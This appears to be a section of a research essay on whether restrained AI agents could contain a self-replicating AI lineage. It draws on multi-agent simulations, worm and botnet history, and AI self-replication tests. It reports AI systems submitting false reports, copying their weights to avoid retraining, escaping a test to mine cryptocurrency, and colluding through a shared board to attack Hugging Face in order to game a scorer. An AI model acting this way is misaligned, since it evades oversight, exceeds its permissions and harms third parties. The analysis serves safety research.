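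The study's main limitation for this question is that none of its programs limit their own copying. Its "cooperators" refrain from theft, but they still copy themselves whenever they can, and every copy destroys another program's code. The study therefore tests the effects of theft rather than restraint in copying. An AI lineage that paid for its servers and never stopped expanding would count as a cooperator. If the result carries over, an unrestrained lineage might spread further by leaving its neighbours' resources alone, which wouldn't help a self-limiting majority keep its share.

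### One greedy agent in a fishery

Language-model agents can promise to hold back and object when others don't. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five agents share a lake, a pasture or a river. In the lake version, the lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, the agents privately choose their catches, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit, so the group can take 50 tons a month from a full lake indefinitely. If fewer than five tons remain, the fishery collapses.

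Most of the 15 models failed, many in the first month. The best, GPT-4o, kept its resource going for the full 12 months in 53% of runs. Agents overused the resource more when the researchers prevented them from communicating. Reminding them what would happen if everyone took too much extended survival by about four months on average. These models are now old, and some newer ones manage the lake perfectly when all the agents cooperate.

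Piatti and colleagues also tested the effect of adding a greedy agent. Four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle on a way of sharing before a fifth joined, instructed to maximise its own profit without regard for the others. The number of runs that lasted 12 months fell from 8 of 15 (53%) to 5 of 15 (33%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The average catch per agent nearly halved. In one successful run, the newcomer took a large catch at first, and the others then persuaded it to take less.

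Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025) ran a harsher test with newer models in *The Subtle Art of Defection*. One of four agents was uncooperative from the start. A separate planning system wrote that agent's strategy and revised it every month as the others reacted. The strategies included taking more than a fair share (often disguised with polite language), false promises, threats and panic buying. The table gives the share of runs that lasted 12 months, with the GPT-4o figures from Piatti and colleagues for comparison.

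| Model | Without a planted defector | With one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% | 33% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 20% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80% | 0% |
| Mistral Large | 33% | 20% |

More capable models were better at sharing among themselves, but this didn't protect them from a defector. Groups collapsed fastest when the defector took more than its share throughout or grabbed resources early. They lasted longer when it relied on false promises, perhaps because this was subtler.

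Under these rules, a single agent can deplete the lake. Suppose three agents take 10 tons each month and the fourth takes 30. In the first month, the lake drops from 100 tons to 40 and recovers to 80. In the second, it drops to 20 and recovers to 40. In the third, there are too few fish for everyone's catch. If the fourth agent had taken 20 tons, the lake would have refilled every month.

A newly started AI lineage couldn't do that much damage. The greedy agent makes up a quarter of its group from the start and can take as much as the lake holds, while one copy among a million uses almost nothing. The fishery is more like a late stage of an invasion, when the defector is already large enough to harm everyone. Also, no part of the lake is closed to the greedy agent, and the other agents in these two studies couldn't remove it from the group. They could only talk, or take more themselves and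 ruin the lake sooner.

### Punishment, reports and exile

Other researchers gave the majority more power. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) describes a simulated fishery with ten agents that follow fixed rules. Punishment sustained cooperation, which quickly collapsed when the researchers switched punishment off partway through.

Language models use punishment less effectively than people do. In a public goods game, players choose how much to put into a common pool that benefits everyone. People contribute about twelve tokens more in the final round if they can pay to punish one another. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found no such gain in models of any size it tested. Players who contributed more received more punishment, which removed the incentive to contribute.

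In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), agents chose each round between a group whose members could pay to punish each other and a group without punishment. According to the summary in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026), traditional language models contributed 69–94% of what they could, while early reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, contributed 27–63% and explicitly reasoned that they should free-ride. If a restrained majority leaves enforcement to its agents, more capable agents may therefore be quicker to notice that they can leave that work to others.

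Even agents willing to enforce rules may enforce them against the wrong targets. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) mixed well-behaved and badly behaved agents in three settings: social media marketing, competing chatbot services and a fishery. Any agent could report another for breaking the rules, and in the simplest version a report led to immediate removal. Badly behaved agents used false reports to get rid of competitors. Some did so after training on unrelated bad advice or insecure code, without being told or trained to misuse reports. In two of the settings, these agents' false reports removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones.

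Better designs reduced the problem by checking reports before acting on them, giving less weight to agents with a record of false reports, and increasing the penalty for each further false report. No design was best in every setting. In the fishery, agents with the bad training mostly reported truthfully, probably because overfishing by others also reduced their own catch. AI lineages that compete for one stock of compute might report each other for the same reason, even if none of them would limit itself.

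In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), Rehm let five GovSim agents make their own laws. The agents wrote the laws as short computer programs, tested them and voted on them, and the simulation enforced those that passed. The laws could limit catches, impose fines, share out savings or exile a member. With plenty of fish, self-government raised the share of runs in which the community lasted and nobody starved from 52.5% to 75%, but this improvement was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for the number of comparisons. When the lake couldn't feed all five agents, the share rose only from zero to 2.5%.

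The agents often proposed exile but rarely approved it. Laws whose preview named a victim made up 17% of proposals, and 1.6% of these passed. To find out why, Rehm took one exile law and varied what voters saw. It passed 8% of the time when the preview named an agent it would remove at once, but 55% of the time when the removal would come only in a later crisis. Two-thirds of voters mentioned in their explanations that the deferred version would remove someone, so most understood that it would.

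Rehm's agents were deciding whether to remove members who had done nothing wrong, so their reluctance doesn't show that they would protect a defector. They became much less willing to exile a peer after reading that removal requires a documented violation, public evidence and a warning, none of which this law provided. The voting pattern gives a restrained majority a reason to agree on general grounds for removal before anyone knows who will be affected, because a vote on each suspected defector might take too long or fail.

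### Agents that can read each other's code

Enforcement would be easier if agents could recognise a defector before dealing with it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, studied games in which players submit programs that move for them and can read each other's code. Two programs could then each cooperate only if the other does, but players who see only moves can't guarantee that their cooperation will be returned.

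The researchers first checked whether models understand such code. Given 239 strategies for repeated prisoner's dilemmas, the models had to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model was right 88% of the time, and 84% after the researchers replaced every name in the code with meaningless text. This accuracy is impressive but too low for finding rare defectors. In a population of 1,000 agents with one defector, an inspector that is wrong about 16% of agents will flag about 160 innocent agents and probably the defector.

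Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had the model Kimi K2 write programs under three sets of instructions. "Cooperative" agents were told to maximise their payoff without deceiving or exploiting others, "deceptive" agents were allowed to mislead opponents, and "payoff maximisers" were told only to maximise their payoff. Each pair of agents played repeatedly, and each agent could rewrite its program after reading its opponent's latest version.

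The researchers used the average payoffs to calculate how a large population of the three types would evolve. If x is a type's share of the population, then

dx/dt = x × (the type's average payoff − the population's average payoff)

so types that earn more than average gain share. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable against a few newcomers of another type, and so was a population of deceptive agents.

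Some invented payoffs show how cooperation and deception can each resist a few invaders. Suppose a cooperative agent gets 3 against its own type and 1.5 against a deceptive one, while a deceptive agent gets 2.5 against a cooperative one and 2 against its own type. If 99% of agents are cooperative, they average 2.985 and the deceivers average 2.495, so deception dies out. If 99% are deceptive, they average 2.005 and the cooperators average 1.515, so cooperation dies out. The two types do equally well when each makes up half the population. With these payoffs, a single defector would fail against a restrained majority, but if restrained agents fell below half, they couldn't rebuild their majority one agent at a time.

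The outcome was different in the second game, the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins and a player loses two points when the other takes a coin of their colour. Plain payoff maximisers eliminated both the cooperative and the deceptive agents, whatever the starting mixture of the three types. Being able to read an opponent's code therefore doesn't always protect cooperation. The agents' programs also inspected the opponent's code most in the first round, while later versions mostly responded to how the opponent had behaved.

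None of these agents copied itself, and the growth rates come from the equation. The games had only two players, so a group couldn't combine against a defector. Real AI agents would be harder to inspect than short Python programs, because much of their behaviour depends on a model's weights, which nobody can yet read like ordinary code. An inspector could more easily check the limits in the surrounding software, such as a cap on how many copies an agent may start.

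### When researchers set the costs

The winner in these simulations often depends on numbers the researchers chose. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025) repeated Boyd and Richerson's model of punishment with language-model agents. When the researchers let the language model set the severity of punishment, defectors took over by the second iteration. When the researchers set high penalties, the whole population became cooperative. The agents punished the right targets in every version, so the outcome depended on the size of the penalty, not the quality of detection.

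Energy requirements can also make a simulated world quite unlike a computer network. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) is one of the few studies in which language-model agents can reproduce. Reproducing takes 150 units of energy, as much as staying in place for 150 steps. That ratio suits animals better than software, because copying a program takes few resources compared with running it. The agents in *TerraLingua* (2026) live on limited energy and sometimes take it from one another, but every agent dies after a fixed lifespan. A defector's copies on a computer network would keep running until somebody shut them down or they ran out of money.

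A simulation with invented parameters can disprove a general claim. Jha and colleagues showed that thieves don't always win when partners meet at random and have no memory. Kulshreshtha and colleagues showed that capable agents can't always persuade a defector to show restraint. We can't infer from either study how likely such outcomes are under other rules. Simulations can also reveal behaviour that nobody designed, such as the false reports in Ye and Steinhardt's experiments. Defenders can prepare for such behaviour even if they don't know how common it will be.

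Researchers can learn more by varying a parameter, such as the effort needed to remove a copy, until the winner changes. If defectors take over whenever removing a copy takes more than a tenth of the effort of starting one, for example, the next step is to measure that ratio on real networks. Jha and colleagues varied theft sizes and efficiencies, and this exposed a weakness in their explanation that they would have missed with a single setting.

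None of these simulations tests the question directly, because none includes a majority that limits its own copying. In a direct test, agents would rent computing time from several owners, and one lineage would ignore the limit. The other agents would have to detect that lineage from imperfect evidence, agree on a response and remove copies that might hide or fight back. Researchers could build this simulation with existing tools, but they would need data from real networks on how long detection takes and how much effort it takes to remove each copy, because the designers of a simulated network decide how hard it is to clean up.

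## The record of computer worms and botnets

Computer worms are the one case in which people have released software that copies itself without restraint among machines whose owners were trying to remove it. Many worms build a botnet, a network of infected machines controlled by whoever released the worm. The machine owners, software companies, internet providers and police who fight worms and botnets correspond to the restrained majority of AI agents. The unclaimed resources are mostly neglected machines.

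### The epidemic model

Security researchers describe the spread of a worm with equations that epidemiologists developed for disease. Suppose N machines have the flaw that a worm uses, and the worm has infected I of them. While infections are rare, each infected machine infects others at a rate b per day. Owners clean infected machines at a rate d. Then

dI/dt = b × I × (1 − I/N) − d × I

At first, nearly all vulnerable machines are uninfected, so the infection grows at the rate b − d. Growth slows as more of the machines the worm reaches are already infected, and stops when I reaches N × (1 − d/b). If b is 1 and d is 0.25, the worm levels off at 75% of the vulnerable machines. If b is less than d, the infection dies out. Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White, two IBM researchers, worked out this condition, the *epidemic threshold*, for computer viruses in 1991.

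Owners can bring a worm below the threshold by fixing the flaw it exploits, even if they clean no infected machines, because b depends on how often the worm finds a vulnerable machine. If they fix the flaw on 80% of machines in this example, b drops from 1 to 0.2 and the infection shrinks, although a fifth of the machines are still vulnerable.

*Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993) compared such models with incidents in a large population of PCs. Only a small fraction of known viruses had turned up in real incidents, partly because many were below the threshold. Infections also grew more slowly than exponentially, which would fit a model in which people mostly exchanged software with others nearby. Many copiers of that period evidently never got started, so famous worms are a selected sample. They are evidence of what happens once a copier is spreading, but not of how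 often one gets that far.

### Slammer

The Slammer worm began spreading on 25 January 2003 among computers that ran certain Microsoft database software. Microsoft had already released a fix for the flaw the worm exploited. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first. Within ten minutes, the worm had infected more than 90% of the vulnerable machines. Infections by the Code Red worm, which infected more than 359,000 machines on one day in 2001, had doubled every 37 minutes.

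The epidemic model accounts for Slammer's speed. *Slammer Worm Dissection* (2003), by the same researchers, reports that each copy contacted an average of about 4,000 internet addresses a second early on. If 75,000 of the roughly 4.3 billion possible addresses belonged to vulnerable machines, one contact in 57,000 would reach one. Each copy would then find a new machine every 14 seconds, and the population would double about every 10 seconds. A doubling time of 8.5 seconds implies about 88,000 vulnerable machines, which fits the researchers' count of at least 75,000.

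After about three minutes, Slammer's copies were making more than 55 million contacts a second and competing for network capacity, which slowed their growth. Soon few vulnerable machines were left. The worm contained no instructions to do damage, but its traffic overloaded networks, leading to cancelled flights and cash machine failures.

Many sites began blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour. This relieved the networks but did nothing to limit the spread, because the worm had already infected almost every machine it could. Slammer was unusually easy to block because its traffic was distinctive and used a channel that few essential services needed. Moore and colleagues pointed out that if a worm had used ordinary web traffic, blocking it could have done more harm than the worm. Defenders would face the same problem with an AI lineage that used the same services as legitimate agents.

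Slammer was easy to notice because it kept trying to spread after it had run out of targets. If it had stopped spreading after ten minutes and lain dormant, defenders would probably have needed hours or days to identify it, and might never have found many of the infected machines.

### Conficker

Microsoft released a fix for another flaw, this time in Windows, on 23 October 2008. The Conficker worm appeared four weeks later. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, cites an estimate that 30% of Windows computers still lacked the fix in January 2009. Estimates of the number of machines infected at the worm's peak range from 5 million to 15 million.

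Machines infected with the Conficker worm looked for instructions each day at a new set of 250 internet domain names. The worm's author could reach them by registering any one of those names, so defenders had to block all 250. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) reports that one organisation, Support Intelligence, began registering such names at its own expense and soon had to ask for financial help. A few months earlier, the security company FireEye had used the same method against the Srizbi botnet. It kept the operators out for about two weeks, but they regained control when it could no longer afford to continue. Both cases fit the free-rider problem in the enforcement models, because one organisation was paying to protect everyone.

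Alarm about Conficker led to a better-supported effort. In early 2009, Microsoft, competing antivirus companies, academics and the organisations that run domain names formed the Conficker Working Group. The worm's author responded with a version that generated 50,000 domain names a day under 110 endings, many of them national ones such as .cn. ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, and its partners then had to contact more than 100 registries, some of which wouldn't block names without a court order.

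If defenders block each name with 99.99% reliability, the chance of missing at least one is 2.5% a day with 250 names and more than 99% with 50,000. Piscitello concluded that this kind of blocking does not scale. But each machine infected with the new version tried only 500 of the 50,000 names a day, so an author who got one name past the defenders would reach only about 1% of the machines that day.

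The group's members told the Rendon Group that their biggest success was preventing the author from controlling the botnet, and that their biggest failure was the cleanup. The success was partial, since the author had moved nearly a million machines to the new version and later used some of them to sell fake antivirus software.

Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) measured that failure across 62 countries in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*. After defenders took over the domain names, infected machines contacted the defenders' servers instead, and the researchers analysed the resulting logs from 2009 to 2014. Infections peaked around the end of 2010, more than two years after Microsoft's fix. The researchers attributed the peak to the worm running out of vulnerable machines. Infections then fell by 37% a year in the median country, but nearly a million machines worldwide were still infected after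 six years.

A decline of 37% a year is about 4% a month, and cleanup at that rate could not stop a lineage that was still doubling every month. Conficker declined despite such slow cleanup only because it had few machines left to infect and its author had abandoned it.

Six of the countries had national centres that helped internet providers notify customers and clean their computers. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that Conficker infections grew more slowly, peaked lower or declined faster in those countries. Internet providers may have ignored Conficker because it no longer seemed dangerous, but infected machines remained open to other attackers. About 15% of the addresses in a newer botnet, GameoverZeus, also appeared in the Conficker log. A day-by-day comparison put the overlap at 6%.

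The software that people used made more difference. Infections per user of a vulnerable Windows version peaked 5.5 times as high in countries with high rates of software piracy as in countries with low rates. People with pirated copies often turn off automatic updates. Asghari and colleagues therefore counted automatic updates among the strongest defences. Two North American internet providers told them that some customers repeatedly ignored warnings and others caught the worm again soon after cleaning their machines. Finland, which had run a notification and cleanup system since 2005, kept its infection rates low for years.

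Conficker never came close to infecting most of the world's computers. At its peak, the number of infected addresses visible in an average hour equaled between 0.01% and just over 1% of broadband subscribers, depending on the country. The true share was higher because many infected machines were switched off at any given time.

### Mirai and its rivals

Mirai, which began spreading on 1 August 2016, infected routers, cameras and other connected devices that still had their factory passwords. Bursztein reports in *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet* that it doubled every 76 minutes at first and had infected 65,000 devices by the end of the first day. The table shows how long each worm would take to grow from a single machine if it kept doubling at its early rate.

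| Worm | Early doubling time | Machines infected | Time needed from one machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer | 8.5 seconds | 75,000 | 2.3 minutes |
| Code Red | 37 minutes | 359,000 | 11 hours |
| Mirai (first day) | 76 minutes | 65,000 | 20 hours |

At the same rate, Mirai would have reached 600,000 devices about four hours later, but it took almost four months. According to eSecurity Planet's *New Research Sheds Light on the Mirai Botnet*, it levelled off at 200,000 to 300,000 devices, reached 600,000 at the end of November, and fell to about 100,000 by the end of February. In late November, a new variant had begun using a different flaw, in home routers, which gave it another group of devices to infect.

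That variant existed because Mirai's author had published the code about two months after releasing the worm. Bursztein's team later identified 33 separate control networks, though some had the same operators and very few grew large enough to take down major websites. Liu and Wang analysed more than 32,000 samples of the worm in *Tracking Mirai variants* (2018).

These botnets competed for the same devices. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* reports that when Mirai infected a device, it shut down competing copies of itself. But Mirai disappeared when the device restarted. If the owner hadn't changed the password, the first worm to reach the device could then infect it.

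A rival worm, Hajime, targeted many of the same devices. According to Radware's *The Rise of the Botnets*, Hajime removed existing infections and then closed the openings that other worms used. Its size is uncertain. Computerworld's *Next-gen IoT botnet Hajime nearly 300K strong* reports that the security company Kaspersky counted 297,499 devices, Symantec had earlier estimated tens of thousands, and a network company found 1.5 million that might be infected.

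Competition helped keep any one botnet from taking over all the vulnerable devices, much as parasites kept the original copier from dominating Tierra. But it did little for the owners, whose devices passed from one intruder to another. Similarly, several defectors among a restrained majority of AI agents might hold one another back while their combined share keeps growing. By contrast, an owner who changes a device's factory password protects it from every worm that depends on that password.

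### Takedowns in 2026

Recent botnets have been larger than Mirai. In March 2026, authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany seized servers and domain names that controlled four of them, Aisuru, KimWolf, JackSkid and Mossad. The US Justice Department said these botnets had infected more than three million devices (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026). Most were household items such as webcams, video recorders and Wi-Fi routers (Tsvetkova, *US says it disrupted botnets that infected over 3 million devices worldwide*, 2026).

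The seizures came more than a year after Aisuru first appeared. According to Krebs on Security (2026), Aisuru emerged in late 2024, and its operators used it in October 2025 to start KimWolf, which could also infect devices inside home networks. In January 2026, a security company disclosed the weakness that had let KimWolf spread rapidly, but the disclosure slowed it only somewhat. Mirai's descendants were also still active that summer. In July, the FBI and Google took down NetNut, a network that *FBI, Google Take Down NetNut Proxy Network Used by Cyber Threat Actors* (Poireault, 2026) links to Mirai variants.

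Authorities have more trouble shutting down a botnet that has no central servers to seize. The machines in the Sality botnet, active since at least 2003, passed instructions directly to one another. *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run* (Kapko, 2026) attributes Sality's long survival to this design. On 31 August 2026, American and European authorities and the security company CrowdStrike used the design against the operators and cut off more than 15,000 infected computers (Martin, *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*, 2026). A CrowdStrike researcher called it the company's most complex botnet takeover.

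Sality had once been much larger. The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026) reports a peak of up to one million machines and more than 11 million associated internet addresses. The number of addresses is a poor measure of its size because one machine can use many over the years. The infected machines still needed cleaning after the takedown, and CircleID's *International Operation Disrupts Sality Botnet After More Than Two Decades* describes that work as only beginning.

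### Which limits depended on fixed code

Defenders failed to stop the fastest worms in the first hours and took years to clean up, yet no worm took over the internet. Each one spread until it ran out of machines with a particular weakness. This limit held largely because worms could not find new ways to spread. When people supplied new ways, as Conficker's author and Mirai's imitators did, the infections reached more machines.

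If each flaw exposes a different random 1% of machines, a worm that can use twenty flaws could reach about 18% of machines, compared with 1% for a worm that can use only one. Conficker's author released five versions in four and a half months. An AI system that adapted as it spread might find new methods much faster. Whether it kept growing would depend on how quickly defenders fixed the flaws it was already using, and they could also use AI to find and fix flaws.

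Adaptation could also remove the limits that worms imposed on themselves. Slammer slowed its own growth by flooding the networks it used, which also drew attention to it. Conficker was designed to use little network capacity so that computer owners wouldn't notice it. An adaptive copier could adjust its traffic to each network.

Cleanup was slow partly because Conficker disabled updates and antivirus programs. Many owners also didn't know their machines were infected or ignored warnings, and many internet providers had little reason to press them. These causes had little to do with the worms' simplicity, so an AI lineage could exploit the same neglect. Automatic updates would work against both worms and AI copiers if they fixed machines before a copier arrived.

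Size and hardware requirements would also limit an AI copier more than they limited these programs. Slammer was 376 bytes, and Mirai could run on a cheap camera. A small language model might take up 5 gigabytes, more than 13 million times as much as Slammer, and would need about seven minutes to cross a connection of 100 megabits per second. Most of the devices in Mirai's network couldn't have run it. A copier could use a stolen account to run a model elsewhere, but its copies would then all depend on that one account.

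This history is also less reassuring than it looks because botnet operators usually want to make money from machines that keep working. The man who knocked 900,000 Deutsche Telekom routers offline with a Mirai variant told a court that he had meant to control them silently, and Conficker's author made surprisingly little use of millions of infected machines. Their restraint is weak evidence about a lineage that would use every machine it gained to make more copies. Slammer came closest to such a lineage, but it couldn't look for a second flaw after it had infected the machines that had the first.

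## Tests and incidents involving current AI agents

Unlike past worms, an AI agent might find new ways into machines as it spreads. To keep growing outside anyone's control, it has to make working copies of itself that make further copies, and the copies have to multiply faster than people remove them. In tests on deliberately vulnerable machines, language models have made copies that went on to copy themselves. None of these tests showed the copies multiplying faster than defenders could remove them.

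### Testing the steps

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a threat model of "rogue replication" in November 2024. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) credits METR with treating agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat.

In April 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, divided self-replication into four areas it could test: obtaining resources, getting a model's weights out of the systems that hold them, starting copies on other machines, and keeping those copies running for a long time. *RepliBench*, the resulting benchmark by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, tested five leading models on 86 tasks in 20 groups. The models could start servers with cloud providers, write programs that spread by themselves, and extract weights from systems with simple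 security. They had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would keep running reliably.

The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, and on the hardest versions of nine of them. A task counts as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds, so a model that succeeds in only 7% of attempts would reach 50%. A defector may not get ten attempts, because a failed attempt can use up its money or alert somebody.

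UK AISI tested the parts of self-replication separately and simulated outside services, such as payment processors, where it could. Success on the parts doesn't guarantee success on the whole, since an agent that completes each of four stages half the time will complete all four in about 6% of attempts if its failures are independent. Black and colleagues concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly. According to Air and colleagues, the institute's measure of self-replication ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

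In May 2026, Air and colleagues reported that a freely downloadable model had spread from one server to three others after a single instruction, with each copy setting up the next. Every target was easy to enter and had no layers of defence. In *Import AI 467*, Clark describes another prototype, from the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute, the University of Cambridge and others. This prototype runs its model on the machines it infects, so their owners unknowingly supply the compute for further attacks.

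Outside experts were less alarmed than the headlines suggested. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who works on AI adoption at a business school, called the system in Air and colleagues' study "a worm with a planner attached". Jeff Watkins, an AI consultant, said that moving files as large as the models around a monitored network would look suspicious. One of the models is 119 gigabytes and would take more than two and a half hours to transfer at 100 megabits per second. Watkins also thought that the most powerful models need too many resources to spread this way. But Casanova-Mazet considered the rate of improvement new. Within a year, the success rate of Anthropic's leading models on the same task had risen from 6% to 81%.

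### Whether an agent would try

The agents in these tests copied themselves because researchers told them to. Evidence on whether an agent would do so without being told is mixed. Air and colleagues report that the UK institute saw no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, but they also review experiments in which models did try. In one study, more than half of the models tried to replicate when researchers put them under operational pressure and gave them access to a cluster of machines. In another, Claude 3 Opus tried to copy its weights elsewhere in 35–80% of trials after training on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It did so in 0.5% of control trials.

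The researchers chose those circumstances expecting them to provoke a reaction, so the results show that some situations can trigger copying, but not how often such situations arise in ordinary use. Agents also sometimes acquire resources without permission outside tests of copying. Live Science mentions a December 2025 study in which scientists linked to the Chinese company Alibaba said an experimental agent had left its test environment and mined cryptocurrency.

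An AI agent doesn't need its own motive to replicate without restraint, because one person can instruct it to. Watkins thought criminals who automate familiar attacks were a more realistic near-term danger than an AI system roaming the internet by itself. Self-limiting agents would have much the same difficulty removing a replicator and its copies if a criminal had started it, although police may be able to arrest the criminal.

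### Small models on cheap devices

The largest models need data-centre hardware, which its owners can switch off. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (October 2026), Zhou and Freeman asked whether much smaller models could spread across household electronics instead. They did the work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

They first checked whether the hardware could run a useful model. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that they bought 15 Android television boxes for about $55 each and split a Google model with 26 billion parameters across them, because no single box had enough memory. It worked, but Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, gives its speed as 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. At that speed, writing 1,000 tokens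 would take about 43 minutes, and an agent may need many thousands to work through a problem.

A copy split this way also depends on every box that holds a piece of it. If each box has a 5% chance of going offline on a given day, all 15 stay online on only 46% of days. The copy would need spare boxes, which would make it larger and easier to notice.

In another experiment, a model with 9 billion parameters got a language model running on eight of nine unfamiliar types of hardware. Small models did better when they could leave notes for later copies. According to Nolan, the success rate rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. A stronger model acting as adviser made no measurable difference, according to Red Code's *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026). A lineage that keeps notes can improve without any change to its weights,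 whereas Conficker needed its author to write each improved version.

The experiment that came closest to replication used eight cloud computers that behaved like Android devices. The researchers put an AI worm on one of them and instructed it to find the others, copy itself to each and start a working model there. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer completed many of the individual steps but made mistakes when they had to carry out the whole sequence. GLM-5.2, a larger open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials. No other open model in the test completed every step, although Zhou and Freeman report that models stronger than GLM-5.2 can as well.

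Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, complained that Anthropic had "engineered" the experiment to succeed. He pointed out that the researchers' own software launched the agents, that the instructions told them to spread, and that the target machines required no password. Saxton reports that Zhou and Freeman concede the last point and treat the spreading results as an upper bound because of it. He quotes them as saying "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

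The trials also leave some doubt about what spread. Red Code reports that the agents installed Llama 3.1 8B, a different model from the ones that planned the work. GLM-5.2 is too large for a cheap television box. If Red Code's account is right, the trials show an agent extending a network of running models, and the new models might not have been able to continue without that agent.

Zhou and Freeman projected that if small models kept improving at their historical rate, they would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. Small replicators that carry their own weights might become possible soon after. But matching GLM-5.2 means passing the same simplified test, in which the break-in was made easy. The projection doesn't show when a replicator could enter properly secured devices and survive attempts to remove it.

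Saxton tested a model with 1 billion parameters on the cheap computer that controls some lights at home. It wrote 13 tokens a second, over 30 times as fast as the linked television boxes. But when told to refuse requests for anything except three listed devices, it produced a command for a garage light that wasn't on the list. A version with 4 billion parameters would have needed more memory than the computer had free. This was one evening's test with six prompts, but it illustrates why a small replicator may struggle on such a device. A model that runs quickly there may make too many mistakes to finish a long task, and a better one may not fit in its memory.

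### Growth against removal

Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator on household devices to double in days. Red Code gives their estimates of the time needed to prepare a device: 28 to 51 hours with the 9-billion-parameter model and 71 to 150 with the 26-billion-parameter one.

If each infected device attempts one set-up every two days and nothing else goes wrong, the lineage doubles in just under four days when 45% of attempts succeed and in a little over two days when 84% do. To stop growth, defenders would need about 19 removals a day for every 100 infected devices in the first case and about 30 in the second.

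This is far slower than Mirai's early growth and would give defenders time to organise. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices* that the replicator would also send large files between devices that don't normally communicate. Internet providers could detect this traffic and quarantine the affected customers, but they would have to act much faster than they did against Conficker.

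Even a large network of these devices would have little computing power. Stanciuc reports that one as big as KimWolf, which infected more than two million devices, would match about 40 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A large AI data centre has many thousands of these chips, so a defector could occupy millions of television boxes and still hold a tiny share of the world's compute. Renting 40 H100s would cost $100 to $160 an hour at the cloud prices that Air and colleagues quote, or roughly $0.9 million to $1.4 million a year. If the defector's copies could earn money, renting servers might be a faster way to grow than infecting devices.

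A defector that took over data-centre machines would gain far more power and could copy itself faster. Each replication in Air and colleagues' tests took 30 to 60 minutes, and they cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. A lineage that doubled every hour would run out of suitable machines long before the 10 days were up. Few internet-reachable servers have the necessary processors, and Air and colleagues think that finding vulnerable ones would probably be the main bottleneck. Reuters' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) points out that Anthropic's experiments didn't demonstrate replication through commercial data centres.

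These tests therefore estimate how fast an agent can add copies under favourable conditions. The removal rate on a real network is unknown, so nobody can tell whether the invasion growth rate would be positive. A direct measurement would need a sealed network with realistic security and a team that tries to remove the copies.

### Spreading by recruitment

Defection can also spread without copying if existing agents join in. The clearest example is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs the attack from more than 70,000 messages and files, and from the records of about 1,300 agent runs.

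OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking ability and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Faults in the test made some agents' tasks impossible. While looking for a way to cheat, those agents noticed others and set up a shared message board. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours of the first message, and about 1,200 took part over the following days. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the test's automated scorer worked.

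METR identified 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. More than 90% of them quickly joined it, though some perhaps only briefly. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined because they thought the research would help many agents and because they were generally inclined to help their peers.

The agents also developed a division of labour. One coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. It appointed some agents as recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to run risky experiments for the group. In several cases, these experiments ended the volunteer's run but gave the others useful information.

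For a restrained majority, recruitment is in some ways worse than copying. A recruit already has a server, a model and a budget, so the defectors can skip the slow set-up work. It also leaves the majority when it joins them. If there are 1,000 restrained agents and 100 defectors, making 100 new copies changes the numbers to 1,000 and 200, while recruiting 100 agents changes them to 900 and 200. Recruitment doesn't change the total number of agents, so a limit on copying wouldn't detect or prevent it. The recruits also bring compute that their owners are still paying for, and they count towards the critical population size in Crawley and Tanaka's model.

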